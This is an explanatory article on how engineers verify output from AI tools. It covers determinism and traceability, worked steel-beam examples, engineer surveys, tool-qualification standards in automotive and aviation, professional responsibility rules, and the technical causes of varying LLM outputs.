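# Verifying AI tools in engineering: explainability, determinism and the checking of variable outputs

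## What engineers expect of software and why AI tools fall short of it

Engineers use software to predict how a bridge, an engine part or a circuit will behave, and a named person is responsible for the result. Verification of AI tools in engineering covers the methods for deciding whether output from a tool built on machine learning is good enough to use in that work. The subject is new, but engineers bring to it checking habits they learned on older software. The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) found in its 2026 digital survey that spreadsheets, automated design programs and finite element analysis (which divides a structure into small pieces and solves for the forces in all of them) are an established part of structural engineering. Engineers expect such programs to give the same output for the same input, and they expect to be able to trace a number back to a formula in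 a book or a clause in a code. Many AI tools fail to meet one of these expectations, and some fail to meet both.

Engineers have a practical reason to be strict about software. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that grew out of a round table at a Brazilian congress, points out that mechanical engineers' decisions end up in physical objects, where safety, traceability and accountability are "non-negotiable".

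### A beam and the basic terms

Take a steel beam 6 m long that rests on a support at each end and carries a load of 10 kN on every metre. Textbooks give its sag at midspan as

δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI)

where w is the load per metre, L the span, E the stiffness of the steel (210 GPa) and I the second moment of area, a number that expresses how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. Software catalogues often call I the moment of inertia. For a section with an I of 8,000 cm⁴ the formula gives 10 mm. If the project allows a sag of one 360th of the span, about 17 mm, the beam passes.

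A spreadsheet that holds this formula is deterministic, meaning it gives the same output whenever the input, version and settings are the same. A tool is either deterministic or not, but its repeatability is a matter of degree, because it measures how often the tool gives an equivalent result when someone runs the same task again under the same conditions. For example, if a chatbot answers "10 mm" in eighteen of twenty attempts, however it words the answer, and "100 mm" in the other two, it is not deterministic, but its repeatability is 90%.

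*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) defines traceability as a link between an output and the inputs, models and processes behind it. The 10 mm is traceable if a colleague can find the table that supplied I, the standard that supplied E, the source of the formula and the version of the program. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (Shah, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) adopts a formal definition of explainability from Chazette and others. A system is explainable with respect to some aspect of it, for some person and in some context, if an explainer can give that person information that enables them to understand the aspect. Explainability therefore depends partly on the person, so "The sag grows with the fourth power of the span" explains the result to a structural engineer but probably not to the client.

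Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means showing that a calculation or tool correctly does what its specification demands. Here, that means checking that the program returns 5wL⁴/384EI and has not mixed up millimetres and metres. Validation means showing that the model represents reality well enough for its intended use. If the builder welds the ends of this beam rigidly to very stiff columns, it no longer behaves like a beam on two simple supports, and the sag falls to a fifth of the calculated value, about 2 mm. The program is still verified, but its model does not represent the beam as built.

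### Two kinds of AI tool

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. ChatGPT and Gemini are assistants built on LLMs. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), a study of AI-assisted analysis at the Swedish jet engine component manufacturer GKN Aerospace, describes the mechanism for mechanical engineers. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, a sampling rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The same question can produce different answers because the sampling rule can pick different tokens each time.

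An agent, by one short definition, is an LLM that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Given a beam calculation, an assistant may write out the arithmetic as text, while an agent may write a small program, run it, read the result and fix the program if it fails. The program makes the arithmetic deterministic, but the model still chooses the formula, units and support conditions, and it may choose differently next time.

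A surrogate model, which is trained on simulation or test data to predict a result without running the simulation, has a different weakness. A firm with several thousand finite element analyses of similar brackets can train a neural network on them and get a prediction for a new bracket in far less time than a new analysis takes. After training, the network's weights (its internal numbers) are fixed, and it usually returns the same value for the same bracket. But nobody can find the 5/384 or the fourth power of the span in those weights. *Toward Generalizable Graph Learning for 3D Engineering AI* (2026) argues that such black boxes remain hard to adopt in simulation practice because engineers must know which regions of a structure, or which patterns in a flow, influence a prediction before they can trust it in a design review, and accuracy alone does not show this.

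The mismatch is clearest in aviation, because its software standard, DO-178C, puts the expectations in writing. Developers must be able to trace every requirement to code and all code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that a neural network cannot be traced this way because its behaviour comes from the training process and the weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. The paper quotes an earlier aviation study, CoDANN II, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". When output is sampled, repeating a test also no longer establishes that the behaviour is unambiguous.

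### How conventional software earned its trust

Engineers' confidence in ordinary analysis programs rests on several kinds of evidence, much of it public. The formulas are in print, and vendors publish benchmark problems with known answers. SOFiSTiK's *Verification of Beam and Section Types I*, from the vendor's 2026 documentation, compares the program's section properties with the analytical solution for fifteen cross-sections, from a plain square to a standard IPE 400 beam. For the second moment of area, I, that solution is the integral of the squared distance from the axis over the area of the section, which any engineer can work out on paper for the simpler shapes.

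Engineers also expect version control. The release notes in Bentley's *RAM Structural System Help* list known errors and how each affects results. One entry describes an error in which a summary report could show wrong areas and moments of inertia for walls that form a closed loop, though the fault was only in the report. An engineer who used the affected version can go back to the jobs concerned. The notes help only those who keep up with the releases, and *Risks associated with using outdated design software* (2025) covers a concern that old versions may be giving incorrect and potentially unsafe results. It was published by CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), a confidential scheme through which building professionals report safety problems so that others can learn from them.

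Long use also contributes to engineers' trust in conventional methods, perhaps more than they like to admit. According to the expert comments in CROSS's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling*, all structural analysis was once linear elastic, and alarm spread when stresses measured in real frames showed little correlation with the calculated ones. Design then became largely a set of procedures that experience had shown to be good enough. Part of that trust therefore came from a long record of structures that stood up, rather than from an exact account of reality.

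This evidence depends on determinism. If a deterministic program passes a benchmark once, the same version will pass it every time, so one test covers every later run of that input. A correct answer from an LLM is one draw from a range of possible answers, so a later run may differ. An engineer who has checked the beam program at three spans also has good grounds for trusting it at a fourth, because a known formula connects them. A surrogate repeats its answer for a tested bracket, but the engineer learns much less about the next bracket from that test because no known formula connects the two.

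### The same wrong answer every time

A deterministic program can still be wrong. If the section table behind the beam calculation lists a second moment of area of 8,000 cm⁴ for a section whose true value is 4,000 cm⁴, the program reports a deflection of 10 mm on every run and every computer. The real beam sags 20 mm and fails the limit.

Such errors do occur. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) was prompted by a reporter who found wrong data for a steel section in a program's database. The previous autumn, the software vendor Dlubal acknowledged a similar fault in its notice *Cold-Formed Square and Rectangular Hollow Sections* (2025). Its catalogue had contained inaccurate moments of inertia for two rectangular hollow sections and overly rounded values for another property of the series. Comparing the values with the steel manufacturer's table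 would have exposed either fault, but repeating the calculation would not.

CROSS's *Unconservative design of flat slab due to software modelling issues* (2024) describes a more expensive case, which involved no software fault. In a large private house, a concrete slab at first-floor level had to carry a blockwork wall that did not line up with the walls below. The designer modelled the wall as a concrete shell in a three-dimensional finite element program. When the model was exported to a two-dimensional program for the reinforcement design, the wall became a line of equivalent stiffness, which acted as a very stiff beam as deep as the wall was high. The program therefore treated the wall as helping to support the slab, when in reality the slab had to support the wall, and it underestimated both the slab's sag and the reinforcement it needed. The finished slab had around 50% of the necessary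 reinforcement, or less than half according to Livesey (2025) in *What we're learning from CROSS*. The error was discovered when cracks appeared, and contractors had to take down ceilings and divert services to fit a heavy steel beam under the wall.

The arithmetic was correct throughout, but the validation failed. Livesey, who heads operations at CROSS, says the missing steps were a check of the modelling concept, a basic hand calculation, an independent review of the model and a review of the final drawings by someone experienced. A hand calculation that treated the wall purely as a load should have given roughly twice as much steel. The CROSS panel adds that a quick look at the stresses in the modelled wall would have shown values impossible in a masonry wall.

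In another CROSS report, the reporter believes that a widely used package combines snow, wind and other roof loads in ways the European code does not require, and applies wrong load factors in some combinations. The CROSS panel commented that faults in software are relatively rare and errors in its use are more likely. It said that only people who can anticipate a program's outputs should rely on it, because nobody else will notice when it goes wrong. This rule is hard to follow with an LLM, since people often consult one because they do not know what the answer should look like. *Make Your Tools Sparkle with Trust*, by Johnson, Bird and colleagues, reports interviews with 18 software engineers. One similarly said that when an AI tool proposes something he would not have come to naturally, he expects more help in checking that it is correct.

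Conventional software is not always as transparent as engineers believe, either. Users of rule-based design systems also call them black boxes, even though every rule is explicit and readable. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues attribute this to chains of rules too long and tangled for a practitioner to follow. A fair comparison is between AI tools and the software engineers actually have, some of which is traceable only in theory.

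### What engineers report

The surveys of the past two years measure trust, which *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* distinguishes from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's decision to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify that decision. A survey can show how careful engineers believe they are, but not whether they should be more or less careful with the tools.

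The most detailed figures come from a survey by Omni Calculator, an online calculator company, of 403 people in the United States in January and February 2026. Of these, 347 used AI tools in their engineering work or studies. Buntz (2026) reports in *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI* that 88.8% of those users trust AI results only with verification, 5.8% trust them without hesitation and 5.5% do not trust them at all. To verify a result, 52.4% usually do a rough calculation by hand and 29.4% consult a manual or textbook. Another 13.8% accept a result if the steps look correct, which is a weak test because a model can write plausible steps to a wrong answer. Among the concerns raised, accuracy and reliability received 295 mentions, data privacy 205 and lack of explainability, the "black box" problem, 100.

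These numbers should be discounted somewhat. The respondents described themselves as engineers or engineering students, and the published percentages combine the two groups. The sponsor, Omni Calculator, also benefits from the message, and its own report, *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), ends with a list of its calculators for each branch of engineering. The report gives 402 respondents, while Buntz gives 403. It also claims that 89% trust results only "after checking them by hand", although barely half named a hand calculation as their method. The broad finding that most users say they check results is still believable. The 86% figure for AI use is harder to apply to engineering practice. A survey of 1,000 professionals in architecture, engineering and construction by the software firm Bluebeam, reported by the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025), put AI use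 at only 27%. Bluebeam asked about AI in respondents' operations, which does not cover students using chatbots for homework.

Structural engineers' associations describe a profession that is interested in new tools but has few rules for using them. In *A Transformative Era*, a survey by the US National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA), almost 30% of respondents used AI tools weekly or daily, about 26% worked in organisations with a formal AI policy, and 85% named transparency as a key area to address. The last figure looks at odds with Omni Calculator's 100 mentions out of 347, but differences in the questions probably account for much of the gap. Omni Calculator let people pick up to three concerns, so the black box had to compete with accuracy and privacy. In its 2026 research, NCSEA concluded that firms must govern their adoption of AI rather than improvise it. In Britain,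 Lockhart's *Digital reflections* describes members of the Institution of Structural Engineers who adopt digital tools quickly but often lack the guidance to use them consistently and confidently.

Shah and colleagues interviewed ten requirements engineers, who turn written requirements into designs that others can build and certify, for at least 90 minutes each. All ten worked in regulated fields such as aerospace, cars, medical devices and energy, and had used AI tools to turn text into system diagrams; three had stopped using the tools. Nine complained of opaque output. One medical device engineer recalled that the tool had left out a requirement for the system to pause, without explanation. A telecoms engineer's two-week design phase took nearly six weeks because of manual validation. The study cannot show how common such experiences are, because it relied on ten volunteers recruited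 through LinkedIn, and the diagram generators they used in 2025 or before are not the agents of late 2026. However, the detail in the interviews shows that "lack of explainability" covers several different complaints.

### Four complaints

An engineer who distrusts an AI tool may mean that its answer is wrong, that the answer changes, that nobody can trace it, or that nobody can defend it in a review. People treat these as one problem, but fixing one may not fix the others.

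Wrong answers are the most common worry in Omni Calculator's survey, and they also account for much of what Shah and colleagues classify as explainability problems. Their interviewees describe a sequence diagram that lacked the interactions between the brakes and the central controller, and a tool that mistook a power-grid "load balancer" for the computer-network device of the same name. An explanation might have helped the engineers find these errors sooner, but a correct diagram would have spared them most of the trouble. In the beam example, a similar error would be an answer of 100 mm caused by a unit mistake, which engineers should catch by checking the number itself, whatever explanation the tool gives.

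The complaint that answers change applies mainly to LLMs. UNC Charlotte's *AI in the Engineering Classroom* describes a class in which the same tool gave students different answers, but the students may have worded their questions differently, so this was not a clean test of repeatability. Omni Calculator's *1 in 3 Americans Received Wrong Calculation Results Using AI* (2026) puts the instability of chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek at up to 69%, with one error often replacing another. The company offers calculators of its own, so it has an interest in this finding too. Whether variation matters depends on what varies. If one run of an agent uses the textbook formula and the next builds a small finite element model, and both arrive at 10 mm, the variation does no harm. If the second run gives 100 mm, at least one of the two is wrong, and the disagreement alerts the engineer to the error,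 which the faulty steel table could not do. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) bases its approach on this distinction. It argues that a process can remain controlled while the LLM inside it takes different paths, provided that no result gains authority before it has passed an explicit boundary. The argument is conceptual and has not yet been tested in practice.

Traceability can fail even when an answer is correct and stable. If an assistant supplies 8,000 cm⁴ for the beam's section without a source, the number cannot go into calculations where every input needs a reference, even if the assistant gives the same correct value a hundred times. An engineer in Shah's study wanted to trace each change in a design back to "the exact sentence or pattern in the input data that triggered it". For surrogates, the missing source is the training data. Engineers want to know the amount,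 quality and diversity of the data that went into a model, according to the *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026), but this information is rarely documented. A result can be traced even if it cannot be reproduced, as *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* also notes. A stored record of the inputs, steps and checks can show where a number came from even if the model would write something else today.

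The last complaint is that AI output is hard to explain to other people. An engineer who presents a design has to answer questions about it from a checker, a client or a certifying authority. One of Shah's interviewees, from the energy sector, said their team does not show AI-generated output to external stakeholders "because we can't explain them properly". Better accuracy would not fully solve this problem. Even if a surrogate model has predicted the behaviour of every test bracket to within a few per cent, an engineer who is asked why a particular bracket is safe can offer little more than that record.

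## Deciding how much checking a use needs and who answers for it

An engineering office cannot check everything an AI assistant writes as thoroughly as it checks a bridge design, and it does not need to. Engineers should grade each use of a tool by the consequences of an error, rather than grade the tool as a whole. Suppose a structural engineer uses the same assistant for three tasks in one day. She asks which clause of the steel code covers beams that may buckle sideways, and has it write a short script that combines the loads on two hundred beams. She then asks it to choose a size for a steel beam that spans 6 m and copies the answer onto a drawing. A wrong clause number wastes a minute of her time, but a wrong beam size can end up in a building.

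The grade depends on how much harm a wrong output could do and how likely a later step in the work is to catch the error. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommends a similar test for AI tools in aviation companies. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that a company may not need to qualify such a tool if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Qualifying a tool means producing formal evidence that people can rely on it for a stated use. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such a check, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

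The later step must be part of the procedure and able to find the error. A general intention to monitor the assistant is not enough, nor is a review that covers the drawing but not the calculation behind it. In the flat slab case that CROSS reported, the harm was large and several ordinary checks could have exposed the missing reinforcement, but the error went undetected until the concrete cracked.

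### How existing standards grade tools

Makers of cars, aircraft and industrial control systems have long graded their software tools along these lines. Their standards cover tools, such as compilers and test programs, that are used to develop safety-related electronics and software. The same reasoning applies to a structural engineer's calculations, although the standards do not govern them.

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers first rate a tool's impact. The rating is TI1 if a fault in the tool could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part of the vehicle nor leave an existing error undetected, and TI2 otherwise. The engineers then rate their confidence that the development process would prevent or detect the fault as TD1 (high), TD2 (medium) or TD3 (anything lower). Together the two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1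 tool is always TCL1. For a TI2 tool, TD1 gives TCL1, TD2 gives TCL2 and TD3 gives TCL3. Despite the name, a higher level means that the tool needs more evidence, not that it deserves more confidence.

The same code generator can be TCL1 in a team that thoroughly tests all the generated code and TCL3 in a team that does not. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At higher levels, the carmaker chooses among four kinds of evidence: a record of earlier use, an assessment of how the supplier developed the tool, tests of the tool itself, or development of the tool to a safety standard. The choice depends on how dangerous a failure in the car would be.

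In aviation, DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the standard prescribes, and if nobody verifies the tool's output. Its companion, DO-330, sets out the evidence needed for each of the five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on what the tool could do wrong and on how critical the software is, rated from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects would be minor.

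| What the tool does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software and could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Automates a verification step, and developers also drop or reduce another step because of its result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Could at worst fail to detect an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, classifies tools by how they can affect the finished software. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the executable code. A T2 tool, such as a test program, can miss a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can put a defect into the code. These classes cover only the harm a tool could do, and for T2 and T3 tools the standard also requires an assessment of how far the developers rely on the tool and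 how it could fail.

The same LLM assistant can fall into every IEC 61508 class if an engineer uses it to draft meeting notes, test cases and control code. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) argues that code generation would need the strictest category of qualification because the code might contain bugs. That is right if developers use the code without verifying it. But a team that reviews and tests LLM-written code exactly as it would a programmer's has not replaced any step that DO-178C prescribes, so it has no reason to qualify the model.

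In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), a research group at the FZI centre in Karlsruhe, adapt the same thinking to LLMs. They rate each use by its impact (low, medium or high) and by the model's autonomy. At autonomy level 0, the model only improves what the user gives it. At level 1, it makes suggestions that an engineer must approve. At level 2, it performs tasks while someone monitors it, and at level 3, its output goes into use without review. The two ratings together give one of four risk levels. At the lowest risk level, a plausibility check within normal quality management is enough. At the highest, the group wants comprehensive validation and a fallback in case the model fails.

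The grid is quick to apply, but autonomy is only a rough proxy for the chance of catching an error. An engineer who approves every suggestion but cannot test them works at level 1 and catches very little. EASA similarly warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Otten and colleagues also list design review assistants as low-risk examples, which is questionable because ISO 26262 and DO-330 both treat a missed error as a failure that matters. If an engineer skips a check because a review assistant found nothing, that use should get a higher grade.

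### Where language models do not fit

These classifications still work for LLMs because they depend on how people use the output, not on how the tool works internally. Qualifying an LLM that falls into a high class is much harder than classifying it, because qualification assumes a tool with a specified job and a stable version.

*ESBMC* (2026) shows what DO-330 expects even of a conventional tool. ESBMC is a program that searches software for errors by mathematical proof. To qualify it, its developers would need a specification of its intended behaviour and limits, a verification plan, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and a system that ensures everyone uses the qualified version. They could write the specification because ESBMC has a defined job, but nobody could write a comparable one for a general assistant that will attempt any question. A firm could specify something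 narrower, such as an LLM application that only reads loads from a table in a fixed format.

Even ESBMC may need a new qualification for each release that changes its capabilities. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* raises the same problem for LLMs, since qualification is slow and expensive while new models appear quickly. The problem lasts longest in products with a long service life. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) lists changing model versions, varying output and poor records of where output came from as reasons to doubt whether a certification would remain valid. A record of earlier use, which ISO 26262 accepts as evidence, also loses value when the model changes, because good results with one model are weak evidence about its replacement.

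DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, explicitly allowed only deterministic tools to qualify. The US Federal Aviation Administration later interpreted this broadly in Order 8110.49, which let a tool count as deterministic if the applicant showed that every possible variation of its output for a given input was correct. The regulator was therefore distinguishing harmless variation from error long before LLMs. A general chatbot cannot meet even this broader definition, because nobody can list its possible answers, but a narrow use with a strict check on every output comes close.

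Developers can also rely on a conventional checking tool instead of the model. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a method in which the engineer writes the specification, an LLM writes Java code within set restrictions, and formal verification tools check the code against the specification. The paper presents the results as evidence towards certification, which it says would still require, among other things, tool qualification, independence and validated requirements. Developers would then need to qualify the checker instead of the LLM. The checker at least has a specification and a fixed version, but qualifying it is still a lot of work, as ESBMC illustrates.

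In most offices, a person will do the checking. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) points out that safety-critical industries already accept tools whose internal workings nobody has certified, as long as qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. This is probably the most practical basis for using LLMs today. However, manual checking takes time, as the telecoms engineer in Shah's study found, and a tired reviewer may approve output too readily.

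### AI-specific rules in late 2026

Most of the new AI standards cover AI built into a product, such as a neural network in an aircraft or a car. They contain little guidance for engineers who use an AI assistant in their own work, and several are still drafts.

EASA's work has advanced the furthest in aviation. Its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that a second proposal will apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA also publishes a concept paper with technical guidance. The latest draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic) and advanced automation, where EASA says the human user may not be present during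 the operation. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list AI-based tools as a separate strand of EASA's 2024–2027 plan. The test of whether someone independently verifies the output comes from a conference paper and is not a binding rule.

The standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing a process standard for machine learning in aviation, which SAE will publish as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it covers AI embedded in aircraft and ground equipment. It is not meant for an engineer's office software. In August 2025 the target date was June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, later gave 31 December 2026, with supporting reports on use cases and other matters to follow in mid-2027.

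ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI systems in production vehicles but gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI (ISO, 2024). Carmakers therefore still have to rely on the tool classes in ISO 26262.

The most relevant documents for AI tools come from the general field of functional safety. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI used only during development, for instance as an offline tool, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will set them. According to the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 includes requirements for using AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. Workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, mention an appendix in the draft on classifying and qualifying AI tools. If that appendix is in the published version, it will be the first place for an engineer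 in these industries to look.

| Document | Edition and status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Issue 2, March 2024; comments on proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal of November 2025; comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still outstanding in September |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | First edition, December 2024; due for revision since February 2026 |
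| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Current edition, January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation; comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026 |

### Who answers for the work

Professional bodies have moved faster than the standards committees, perhaps because their central rule is old. Under *Calculation models*, the guidance on LLMs from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, whoever used the LLM to create the work is responsible for its quality. The guidance advises engineers to treat the model as an inexperienced junior. A checking engineer should review its output like a graduate's work and, for calculations, must know the process well enough to confirm that the steps are right.

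The guidance also advises engineers to ask about one aspect of a design at a time, such as the bending resistance of a beam, and to require clause and equation numbers. They should have the design code open as they work, because models sometimes invent equations. The comparison with a graduate gives a sensible amount of checking, but the Institution notes that it is limited, because a sensible graduate would ask for help, while a model is overconfident and unlikely to do so.

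The guidance's claim that LLMs cannot reliably perform calculations is out of date. The guidance supports it with an answer that ChatGPT, running GPT-4, gave about its own reliability in June 2025. That was weak evidence then, and models have improved greatly since. An agent that runs code also avoids much of the arithmetic risk. But the rule on responsibility still applies, because it does not depend on how good the model is.

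The Institution of Structural Engineers is stricter about checking and strongly discourages anyone from using an LLM, without human review, to judge whether a design is correct. Designers may use an LLM to find omissions in their own reasoning, but once they issue the work for review, a competent chartered or licensed engineer must check it and accept responsibility.

How independent that engineer must be depends on the structure. The Design Manual for Roads and Bridges, the UK standard for motorways and trunk roads, has four check categories. For the simpler structures in Categories 0 and 1, the checker may come from the design team. Category 2 requires a separate team, which may be from the same organisation, and Category 3 requires a separate organisation. For Categories 2 and 3, the Institution also wants the software to be independent. The designer must record which LLM they used, and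 the checker should not use that model or any tool built on it.

This rule is harder to follow than it looks, because many company tools are thin layers over a commercial model. A designer and a checking firm may use products with different names that run on the same model and share its weaknesses. Both firms need to find out which models their tools run on. Using different models removes the most obvious common cause of error, though models from different companies can still make the same mistake.

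The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* recommends that firms have a written AI policy with a risk assessment, review of AI-produced designs by a senior engineer, and a way to report concerns that can lead to the firm shutting down an unsafe tool and tracing the projects it affected. It also suggests keeping AI tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand the process. Many jurisdictions legally require "competent persons" to carry out design, so a firm that hands design work to an AI tool has to ask whether it still meets that requirement, a question the paper raises but leaves open.

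Surveyors already have a dedicated professional standard on responsible AI use, which the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) brought into force in March 2026. Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026) report on RICS surveys of 3,148 professionals in construction and commercial property. In construction, 43% of respondents said their organisations were not aligned with the standard, compared with 32% in commercial property. Among these respondents, more were unaware of the standard than knew of it but had not yet conformed. The surveys date from the first quarter of 2026, when the standard was new, so the lack of alignment probably reflects limited publicity more than resistance.

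In the United States, the main concept is responsible charge, which the model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying defines as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. Each state licenses engineers under its own law, but many of these laws resemble the model law. An engineer may seal only documents prepared under their responsible charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers has long held that reviewing documents after others have finished them does not qualify.

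This is more demanding than the British comparison with a graduate might suggest. If an agent sizes all the beams and an engineer then reads through the results, she has reviewed the work but arguably not directed it. She would have a stronger case for having directed it if she had set the loads, design method and limits beforehand and made the important choices herself. The definition concerns control over the work and does not mention AI, so state boards will have to decide how much direction an agent needs.

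### One assistant, three uses

The engineer who asked about sideways buckling has the easiest case. The assistant answers "clause 6.3.2", and she looks it up in Eurocode 3, the steel code. If the clause does not exist or concerns something else, she will notice at once. She may also notice that 6.3.2 is the number in the first generation of Eurocode 3 and that the second generation puts the subject in 8.3.2. Under ISO 26262, detection is high, so the use needs no qualification. The grade changes if she asks for every clause that applies to the beam, because looking up the listed clauses will confirm that they are relevant but will not reveal one that the assistant left out. To find omissions, she needs her own knowledge of the code or an office checklist.

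The script needs more care because an error would affect two hundred beams and could look ordinary. Suppose one beam carries a permanent load of 6 kN/m and a variable load of 4 kN/m. With the usual Eurocode factors of 1.35 and 1.5, the design load is 14.1 kN/m. If the script wrongly treats the permanent load as helping the structure, it uses a factor of 1.0 and reports 12 kN/m, about 15% too low. It runs without an error message either way, so a clean run is little evidence that the result is correct. In the related field of construction safety, *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) tested LLM-written scripts and found that 45.3% of those that ran without error violated requirements set by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. That figure comes from safety rules, not load combinations, and newer models may do better.

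The engineer does not have to qualify the assistant to use the script, because an ordinary script is a deterministic tool. She can read it, work out several beams by hand, including one where the permanent load helps, and store the tested version with the results. If she later asks the assistant to change a line, she has a new script and must test it again.

The beam size has the highest grade if the engineer copies it straight onto the drawing, because a wrong size could harm people and no later step is certain to catch it. A quick calculation can partly check the size. Under the same total load and sag limit as the beam in the previous section, this one needs a second moment of area of about 4,800 cm⁴. But a beam that meets the sag limit can still buckle sideways or crush at its supports, so she still needs to put the proposed size through a complete design check, for example in a program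 her office has already verified, with loads and support conditions she has set herself.

After that check, the assistant's answer is only a first guess, and its reliability mostly affects how often she has to try another size. She can show a reviewer the calculation that justifies the beam, and under the American rule she can also show that she controlled the choice. If the beam belongs to a Category 3 bridge, an outside organisation must still check it, and the handover documents must name the model she used.

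## Finding and controlling the causes of varying outputs

Suppose an engineer asks an AI assistant how far a 6 m steel beam will sag. Most runs give 10 mm, but a few give 2 mm, which would be right only if stiff columns held both ends rigidly. She needs to find the cause of the difference before she can remove it. The model may have picked a different word by chance, or the assistant may have retrieved a different document. Some remedies work only for firms that run the model on their own computers.

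### How a model picks the next token

An LLM first cuts the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers of calculation, mostly multiplications of large matrices, in which each token's numbers take in information from the tokens before it. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax formula then converts the scores into probabilities:

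pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the engineer did not mention the supports, and the model has just written "I will treat the beam as". To keep the arithmetic short, assume only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simply (supported) | 5 | 98.2% | 86.7% | 66.5% |
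| fixed (at both ends) | 3 | 1.8% | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| continuous | 1 | 0.03% | 1.6% | 9.0% |

A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores and makes the leading token more likely, while a high temperature makes the probabilities more even. To choose a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and draws a random number. At T = 1, a number below 0.867 gives "simply", and one between 0.867 and 0.984 gives "fixed". A seed is the starting value of the random number generator, so the same seed produces the same draws.

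Some services also offer a top_p setting, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens. OpenAI explains in its API reference (the manual for programmers who call its models) that a top_p of 0.1 keeps only the tokens that make up the top 10% of the probability. In the example, a top_p of 0.8 at T = 1 leaves only "simply".

The choice affects everything the model writes next. "Simply" leads to the usual formula and a deflection of 10 mm, while "fixed" leads to wL⁴/384EI and 2 mm. The model may correct the unsupported assumption later, but this is not guaranteed.

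### Why temperature zero is not enough

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. This removes chance from the selection, but the same prompt often still gives different answers because the scores can change slightly from run to run.

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after every addition. The order of a sum can therefore affect its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme example. A computer returns 0 for (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding when it is added to 1e20 (1 followed by twenty zeros), but it returns 0.1 for 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20). The company also summed eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random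 orders and got 102 different results, all very close to zero.

Thinking Machines Lab found that outputs vary mainly because of the way servers group requests. To save time, a server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects how the graphics chip (GPU) divides up its sums, which can change the output. Many people instead blame the GPU's parallel processors, which may finish their work in a different order each time. But when the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical every time.

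*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last step with a sum of four numbers. When a server handles a single request, it may split the sum between two processors and get (a + b) + (c + d). When it handles four requests at once, all the processors already have enough work, so one processor adds the four numbers in sequence: ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits. The server would produce exactly the same results if it received the same complete set of requests, but users can't control what other people send.

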